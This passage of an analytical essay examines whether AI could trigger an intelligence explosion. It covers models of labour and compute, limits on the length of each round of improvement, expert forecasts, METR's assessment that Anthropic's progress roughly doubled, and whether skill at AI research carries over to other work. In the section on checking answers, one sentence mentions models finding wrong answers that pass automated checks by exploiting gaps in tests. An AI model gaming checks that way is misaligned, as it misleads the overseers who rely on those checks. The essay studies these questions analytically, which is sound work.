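The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If compute stays fixed and AI doubles effective labour, progress speeds up by 46%; doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace. Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from the incentive to expand it, so his figure of under 50% is a plausible correction rather than a measurement.

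The formula also raises the value of *r* needed for an explosion. If only the labour term grows, *r* has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate. Of the central estimates for AI given earlier, only the one for language models, 1.9, is that high. The formula assumes that labour can partly make up for missing compute, which is arguably a better guess than either of Whitfill and Wu's extremes.

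A randomised trial that varied labour and compute separately could replace these guesses. A company would randomly assign comparable research teams to get extra labour (from people or AI agents), extra compute, both or neither. Compute would be a significant bottleneck if extra labour helped only the teams that also got extra compute, but not much of one if labour sped up research about as much without it. The trial would need to include problems at the scale of leading models, since smaller ones might make labour look more useful than it is. It would also need to run long enough to show whether teams learn to manage with fewer experiments.

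### Data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data. Cunningham and colleagues cite him among the researchers who think a lack of high-quality data could hold back AI capabilities. Comparisons of models from different years often cannot separate better algorithms from better data, because a new model that needs less compute for the same score may have been trained with a better method or on better examples. For instance, removing duplicated text from web pages makes training more efficient without changing the model's design.

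If Millidge is right, the consequences depend on where better data comes from. AI systems can filter text and remove duplicates, so an automated laboratory could do this itself, though it can remove the same duplicates only once. Replacing new material from human experts would be harder. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, new internet data will arrive too slowly to keep AI improving at its present pace. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better at the task than they are.

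By contrast, a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and co-authors, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that it has allowed models to learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would themselves relieve a shortage of data. The disagreement is partly about how to classify improvements, but it matters for an intelligence explosion because a laboratory can reuse a better learning method without collecting new data.

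AI companies have a partial way around the shortage. In mathematics and programming, a model can make many attempts at a problem, a program can check which ones succeed, and training can reinforce the methods that worked. The model generates its own examples, and nobody has to know the answer in advance if a program can recognise it. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research is well suited to this approach, since an agent can change a training program and see whether the resulting model learns faster. In biology, feedback from the real world is slower, noisier and more expensive.

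This reply to the data problem needs compute, because every attempt and every check uses chips. Karpathy's agent could test a change in about five minutes on a single chip because the model was tiny. Checking whether the same change helps a leading model can take a large training run, so the best data about what works at scale also takes the most compute to produce. Automatically checked tasks may therefore replace a shortage of human examples with a shortage of compute for experiments. They also favour skills that a program can score, which may not include judging which problem to study.

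Researchers could test Millidge's claim by training four models with the same amount of compute, one for each combination of old or new algorithms with old or new data. If most of the improvement appears when only the data changes, he is right about that period. Testing whether synthetic data can sustain progress would take longer. A company would stop adding human-made data and let each generation of models produce the training material for the next, with compute fixed. It would then test the models on research tasks they had never trained on, including some that only human experts can judge.

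## How fast and how far an explosion could go

If shortages of people, chips and data do not prevent an intelligence explosion, its speed depends largely on how long each round of improvement takes. In Ray Solomonoff's extreme example, computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months and so on, reaching infinity within four years.

Real factories could not keep to this schedule, because the eleventh doubling would take 17 hours and the twenty-first about a minute. In that minute, AI would have to design, build and switch on a complete new generation of computers.

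Hans Moravec later found that speeds do not have to double each round to reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose the machines of generation *n* are *n*² times as fast as the first, so the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on of the first round's time. These fractions add up to about 1.64, so if the first round takes two years, infinitely many rounds would take about 3.3 years. If the machines are only *n* times as fast, the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up without limit, so machine speed grows exponentially but never reaches infinity.

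### Why the length of a round matters

Economic models usually treat improvement as continuous. In those models, growth that is faster than exponential normally reaches infinity at some date. Ord points out that AI improves in rounds. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so growth can't reach infinity in a finite time.

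Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round takes a year and squares the level of the technology, which goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six months, three months and then six weeks. It keeps falling towards zero, but the level is finite on every date.

The table shows how many years it takes to complete a given number of rounds when the first takes two years. In the last column, each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, but never less than three months.

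| Rounds completed | Each takes half as long as the last | Generation *n* is *n*² times as fast | Generation *n* is *n* times as fast | Halving, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 10.4 | 27.8 |
| Infinitely many | 4 | 3.3 | never | never |

Ord proves that singular growth in rounds requires two things. The rounds must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, which he calls the Zeno condition. The gains must also add up without limit, though each can be tiny and smaller than the one before. Even enormous and growing gains produce no singularity if the rounds shrink slightly too slowly.

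He concludes that a feedback loop of this kind by default produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the word "singularity", also doubted that anything would reach infinity, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

A minimum length for each round of improvement would also slow growth long before it approached infinity. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, nine doublings of software take 17 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks, assuming the laboratory uses every improvement immediately. If it could upgrade its AI researchers only every three months, the same equation would give about 27 months for the nine doublings. Growth would also no longer become infinite in a finite time, as it does at 19 months in the original calculation.

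### From seconds to decades

In the shortest loops, an AI agent rewrites its own prompts and tools in seconds while its underlying model stays the same. These loops look the most explosive, but Ord thinks they would soon run out of gains because they change so little of what makes an AI system good at research.

The loops that take months or decades, such as training a new model or replacing the machinery that prints chips, can achieve more, and AI might shorten them considerably. A laboratory could train smaller models, or fine-tune an existing one instead of starting again. But Ord expects each loop to have some minimum time that further progress cannot remove. He finds it quite plausible that an explosion would go through the following phases:

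1. Human researchers drive steady exponential progress.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and progress settles into a new and much steeper exponential.
4. The technology approaches a ceiling and growth levels off.

The third phase could be extremely disruptive even though growth is no longer accelerating. If automation made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that speed, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

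This sequence also makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. Suppose an index of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued for a year, the index would rise about 310-fold, but it would stay finite however long the pattern lasted. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because slow growth at one level can give way to much faster growth at another. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know whether it is rising or falling and how much shorter the rounds can get. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which seems a cheap and useful requirement.

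The choice of index matters too. A time horizon could become infinite simply because the system completed every task of the tested kind. The system might still learn slowly or lack originality.

### How many researchers can work at once

Full automation would give a company far more researchers, but they might not all be useful at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. The factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the staff, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

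The Jones equation has no such limit, so Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, adds a ceiling on the research effort a laboratory can use at once. Better tools raise this ceiling. An accurate simulator would let the robot factory test many changes at the same time, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents similarly lets an AI laboratory use more research effort at once.

Whether automated research accelerates then depends partly on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises even more slowly, progress might become exponential at a higher rate, with no further acceleration. An *r* above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, though an *r* below 1 still rules one out on fixed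 inputs.

AI research has two obvious sources of such limits. Training runs and experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't speed up any single one. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. This should be easier for AI systems than for people, since copies can start with identical knowledge and share everything they record. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, but that number would still be limited.

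He has not measured how fast the ceiling rises, and hardly anyone else has tried. One could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time and see at what size extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much the software raises the ceiling. Progress could be rapid even with a low ceiling, because individual agents might also become more intelligent.

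### The size of a software explosion

In 2025, Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how much progress a software explosion would bring, starting from the point at which AI can fully automate AI research. Their simulations draw on ranges of values for how much faster software progress becomes at that point, the returns to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They guess there is about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. These are years of progress at recent rates, which include gains from extra chips, but in the explosion all of the progress would have to come from software.

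The first of these probabilities is separate from their estimate, also about 60%, that progress would accelerate at first. A large enough jump in speed at the moment of automation could deliver three years of progress in one even if the pace slowed afterwards.

Their assumption that *r* falls steadily to zero makes long explosions difficult. If *r* starts at 1.2, their median estimate, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limit. With 30 doublings, software would improve 32-fold before its progress began to slow. If *r* starts at 2, progress accelerates for half of the doublings.

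The distance to the limit is the weakest part of the estimate. Davidson interviewed people about how AI software might become more efficient than the human brain and by how much, then asked others to review the answers. He describes the results as especially speculative. A reader argued that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions, and Davidson called this a fair criticism.

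### Possible ceilings

Several limits could stop an explosion, and some may be very close. The AI systems that start the process might lack an ability they need to continue it. They might also lack data, since much of what people know about physical skills or how a particular office works has never been written down. More intelligence would help them gather this data, but it would still take time.

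The limits of neural networks are probably further off. By adulthood, a person has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, while a large language model trains on trillions. This several-thousandfold gap is evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, although evolution gave people a head start and neural networks might never learn as efficiently as people do. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network could fall far short of the best possible algorithm.

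To get past the limits of software, AI would have to improve the design of chips or build many more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat these as separate feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Both depend on factories, so they would probably run more slowly than the software loop. Improvements to silicon chips would also reach a limit, possibly far below what physics allows. Energy would eventually limit both loops, but the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much as humanity uses, enough for energy use to double about 44 times.

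Intelligence itself may also have limits. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn facts about the world, could lose a game from a hopeless position, and could not predict some chaotic systems far ahead. Nothing suggests that human researchers are near any of these limits, so an explosion could still do harm. Limits that would be reached sooner matter more for how far the first explosion would go, and nobody has measured them well.

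### Forecasts of acceleration

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. Progress would count as three times as fast if "effective compute" grew by as large a factor in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, so doubling computing power while halving the amount that algorithms need makes a fourfold increase.

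The median answer was 20% among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8% among ten "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions. When both groups were asked to assume that AI could outperform people on month-long open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed. The experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. There were 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so these figures are little more than a record of informed opinion before the main evidence was available.

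*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, was much bolder, with AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The team's forecasts have since moved a long way in both directions. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one model initially gave Lifland a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder. A revised version in May gave 2029, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052. In December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reported that modelling changes had pushed the median for full coding automation three to five years past the original forecast.

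Forecast dates then began to move earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

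The largest recent change came in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A large revision was reasonable because they had expected much less acceleration by this point. But the revision relies heavily on an estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold.

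Paul Christiano defended a gradual takeoff in 2018 but now expects very rapid progress very soon and has called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Many sceptics have not changed their minds. During 2025, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, as he explains in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

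In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a much higher figure, a chance of at least 60% that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He argues that most AI progress comes from patient engineering, in which developers make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. AI is already good at much of this work. In one Anthropic test, models had to speed up the training of a small language model. Their average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

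Clark thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, though he noted that its successes in mathematics might be exceptions. That doubt has weakened considerably since May, at least in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving a problem of the Millennium Prize kind was around 2054. Clark's forecast also concerns automation, and a company could automate all its research without getting a self-sustaining acceleration.

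Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. He blames his error partly on not knowing whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and on giving too little weight to the chance of further acceleration.

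The record is less one-sided for shorter forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that the median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close to the actual results. Todd's results are a good reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 8% in the METR pilot, since that group did worst in his comparison. They are weaker evidence on whether the experts' 20% was too low, because someone can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right about how quickly automated research would run into limits.

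## What has been measured inside AI companies

The best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development comes from a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and test of success.

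### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Much of its evidence therefore came from the company it was assessing.

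The main public measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. This second range matters more, because the confidence interval is calculated assuming one method is right, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

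When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may understate how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

Adding the latest unreleased internal models, by contrast, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. These models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace, though one could argue that from the public models alone.

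METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Extra compute for experiments could still have contributed, which is why Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share, described earlier, is below 50%.

Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

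There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. On the other hand, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations probably did not bias them towards finding one.

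Anthropic's own estimates were similar. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version read by METR, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic and METR therefore disagreed only about whether the figure was above or below two, but this is not independent confirmation because both relied on Anthropic's data.

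The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had seen from current ones.

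### Longer tasks

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR updated its time horizons. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best models could handle tasks of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

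This is a smaller acceleration than the one METR found at Anthropic. Tadepalli's earlier calculation used a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. A drop in doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.6 makes the pace about a fifth faster, not twice as fast. The comparison is rough because the horizons cover public models from several companies and the two measures use different scales.

Outside researchers have found the trend more reliable than the individual horizons. METR estimates how long each task takes a person, often from only a few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the uncertainty in those estimates and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But if the estimates were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of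 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line fitted to the whole history of AI time horizons does not show this difference.

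A time horizon also measures what a model can do, not how much research a company gets done with it. Most of the tasks used to measure it involve software, and Epoch AI found a similar limitation in its study of acceleration. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. Progress on another test, which gives models no external tools, had not accelerated in the same way, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

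### The companies' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much their staff use AI.

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of code contributions written by Claude | not given | over 90% (September 2026) |
| Anthropic | Daily code per engineer, compared with 2024 | about 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | over 45 times (third quarter) |
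| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday in research | below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August) |

The first figure, from Anthropic's October securities filing, measures who wrote the code. An engineer may still have decided what to build, described it in detail and reviewed the result. The share of research led by Claude is closer to what matters for an intelligence explosion, but it depends on Anthropic's own models' judgements of how far AI had taken over each kind of work, and "led" still means working under human supervision. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the trend and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend could slow, though, because the easiest work was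 presumably handed over first.

OpenAI's figure comes from its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent workdays are not the work of 3.1 people. An agent can spend eight hours on a mistake, and several can run at once for one researcher. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000.

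Some of OpenAI's other evidence is closer to research itself. In August each active experimenter ran more experiments than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents may not account for all of the increase. Researchers also asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its office hours for troubleshooting. The drop in requests for help is small but persuasive evidence, because nobody was trying to make that number look good.

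OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably not speed up as much as these measures suggest. As agents take over some tasks, the remaining ones take up more of researchers' time and limit the overall pace.

### Why more code need not mean more progress

A researcher might spend half the week writing code and the other half choosing questions, planning experiments and interpreting results. If every project needs a fixed amount of both, instant coding could at most double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that extra code is useful without a matching increase in other work, or that much of it has little value.

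A common assumption in economics lies between these possibilities. Extra code always helps, but each addition helps less:

research output ∝ (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises about 2.8-fold. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code has risen only fourfold and output has doubled. Even the 2.8-fold gain is in researchers' labour. Under the formula used earlier, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, it would make software progress only about 1.8 times as fast if compute stayed fixed.

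When code takes almost no effort to write, people also build things they would not have bothered with before, such as an extra chart or a tool that one person uses once. Some of the code goes into products rather than research. Anthropic's own figures suggest that the amount of code is a poor guide to progress. If its two counts use the same definition, code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, but METR found no comparable jump in how fast the models were improving.

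An alternative to counting lines of code is to ask researchers how much AI helps them, but people judge this badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that code from AI agents rarely passed a manual review. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than the agents of late 2026, so the trial no longer shows whether AI helps programmers, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

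More recent self-reports are much higher. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers thought AI had raised their productivity by a factor of 1.4 to 2 (Cunningham and colleagues). Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic staff estimated about a twofold gain with Claude Opus 4.6 and about fourfold with Mythos Preview. Todd also gives Ryan Greenblatt's lower estimate of 1.6-fold. By November, Anthropic staff informally put the gain at about twelvefold.

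The rise from two to twelve is probably informative, since the same kinds of people were answering similar questions about successively better models, but the individual numbers are much less so. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A randomised trial inside a company would provide far better evidence, and Cunningham and his co-authors list one among the data they would most like to see.

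### Research without a clear answer

Most of these measures favour work that a program can check. Research also involves deciding what is worth studying, and the evidence on how well AI does this is more limited and more mixed.

METR's November update included some tasks that are hard to score. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. This failure is significant because designing a good test is ordinary work for an AI researcher. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the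 skilled people it tested.

Anthropic has compared research decisions made by Claude with those made by human researchers. It reported that in April 2026 its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic was testing its own model, however, and a model that picks the better next step in an existing project may still be poor at starting a new one.

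Other studies reviewed by Cunningham and colleagues give mixed results on AI's research ability. Chenglei Si and co-authors found in 2025 that experts rated research ideas from AI highly compared with those from people. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra let AI attempt four research projects on its own and found weaknesses in both its research taste and its execution. Ratings of ideas probably overstate the models' research ability, because an idea that seems good can fail when somebody tries it.

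People still make most of the important choices, according to OpenAI's usage data. High-level planning accounts for only a tiny share of the text its agents produce, but this understates how much planning they do, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. Human corrections are a better guide. Researchers had to step in at least once on more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents' success rates rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty.

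OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Its target for a full automated researcher is March 2028. METR similarly judged that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" and thought such contributions might come soon.

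### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

AI can speed up research without the acceleration sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues tried in September to estimate how close the loop was to doing so, by multiplying three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They use an *r* of 1 for returns to research and 6.5 for the last term. Across past models, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute has been associated with about 6.5 more points, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for every point.

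Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point adds roughly 15% to research effort, 4.5 points roughly double it. With an *r* of 1, doubling the effort is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate even as ideas get harder to find, and a larger increase speeds up progress. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

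To estimate the real gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies could not show that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over those 16 points:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and his co-authors think fourfold is probably too high, so they find the result reassuring, although they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

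The calculation is mainly useful for showing which numbers matter. The fourfold figure is a self-report with all the weaknesses described above, and it comes from staff using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also measures help with people's work, but research effort also includes compute. If labour has a weight of 0.55, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

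A different *r* could change the answer in the other direction. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of the assumed threefold, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%.

| Assumptions | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 15% | 5% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
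| Both changes | 7% | 5% |

The loop already sustains itself in the third row, but falls short in the other three. The inputs are too uncertain for us to determine from this calculation which side of the threshold Anthropic was on, even in September.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster, so the speed-up METR found two months later does not settle the matter. Before rounding, the original estimate is 56% of the threshold. Each gain in capability then leads to a further gain 56% as large, which leads to another 56% as large as that, and so on. The series 1 + 0.56 + 0.31 + … adds up to about 2.3. If staff and compute kept growing at their old rates, capabilities would end up growing about 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI's help, and would then stop accelerating. Based on the September calculation, one would therefore expect the pace to roughly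 double.

The November evidence on researchers' productivity is harder to reconcile with it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked backwards from METR's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration, so algorithmic progress must have sped up more than twofold, and she allows a range of two to three. If experiments and labour matter about equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out faster when research goes faster, so after several months the gain needed is higher still, perhaps tenfold. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

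The agreement is encouraging, but the chain of rough assumptions and the informal survey could both be wrong. If both figures for staff productivity are right, the gain tripled, from fourfold to twelvefold, between about April and November. That is at least 15% per point if Anthropic's best models improved by no more than seven points over that time, or by no more than four if labour has a weight of 0.55. Anthropic knows how many points its internal models gained, and it could publish that number and a better measure of its researchers' productivity without revealing how it trains its models.

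## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast covers only tasks with a clear goal and a clear test of success. Much of the work people do has neither. Faster AI progress could therefore make models far better at improving training code but hardly any better at running a hospital ward.

Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise output in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. A company can use a model that is good at improving algorithms to improve them further, even if the model is useful for nothing else. The researchers call this division a strong simplification, because the abilities that improve algorithms probably overlap with those needed for much of mathematics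 and programming.

Narrow progress can speed up while broad progress slows down. In the earlier calculation with an *r* of 1.39, the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling also adds 10 points to some measure of broad ability, and each later doubling adds 60% as many points as the last. Broad ability then rises by 2.2 points a month during the first doubling, 1.8 during the second and 1.4 during the third. Its total gain never exceeds 25 points, however many doublings follow.

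If each doubling added 90% as many points as the last, the monthly gains would be 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1, and broad progress would accelerate too. At 76%, the monthly gain would stay constant, because the gain per doubling would shrink as fast as the time per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per doubling could shrink quickly if other kinds of work depend on data that better algorithms do not supply.

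### The cost and delay of checking an answer

Progress is uneven largely because models can learn from huge numbers of their own attempts only where a program can check the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as the fields where this works. Even in these fields, a model can find a wrong answer that passes the check, such as a program that exploits a gap in its tests.

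If a check takes one second and a company runs a thousand at a time, a model can learn from 86 million results a day. A year-long drug trial gives one result per patient. The table gives rough figures for typical tasks in seven kinds of work.

| Work | How one finds out whether it succeeded | Delay | Cost of each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program checks every step of a proof | Seconds to hours | Very low |
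| Code | Run it against tests | Seconds to hours | Low |
| Protein design | Make the protein and measure it | Days to weeks | Moderate |
| Physical work | See whether the robot finished the task | Minutes | Moderate, plus breakages |
| Law | An expert reviews the work, or a court rules | Hours, or years for a ruling | High |
| Medicine | Follow what happens to patients | Days to decades | High, with a risk of harm |
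| Management | Watch the organisation's results | Months to years | Very high |

A quick check may also measure the wrong thing. A lawyer can review a contract in an hour and judge whether it looks sound, but only a dispute would test whether it holds up. Management decisions are even harder to check, because nobody can rerun the year with only that decision changed. Most occupations mix several kinds of task, so AI may get very good at part of a job long before it can do the rest.

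### Theorems and proteins

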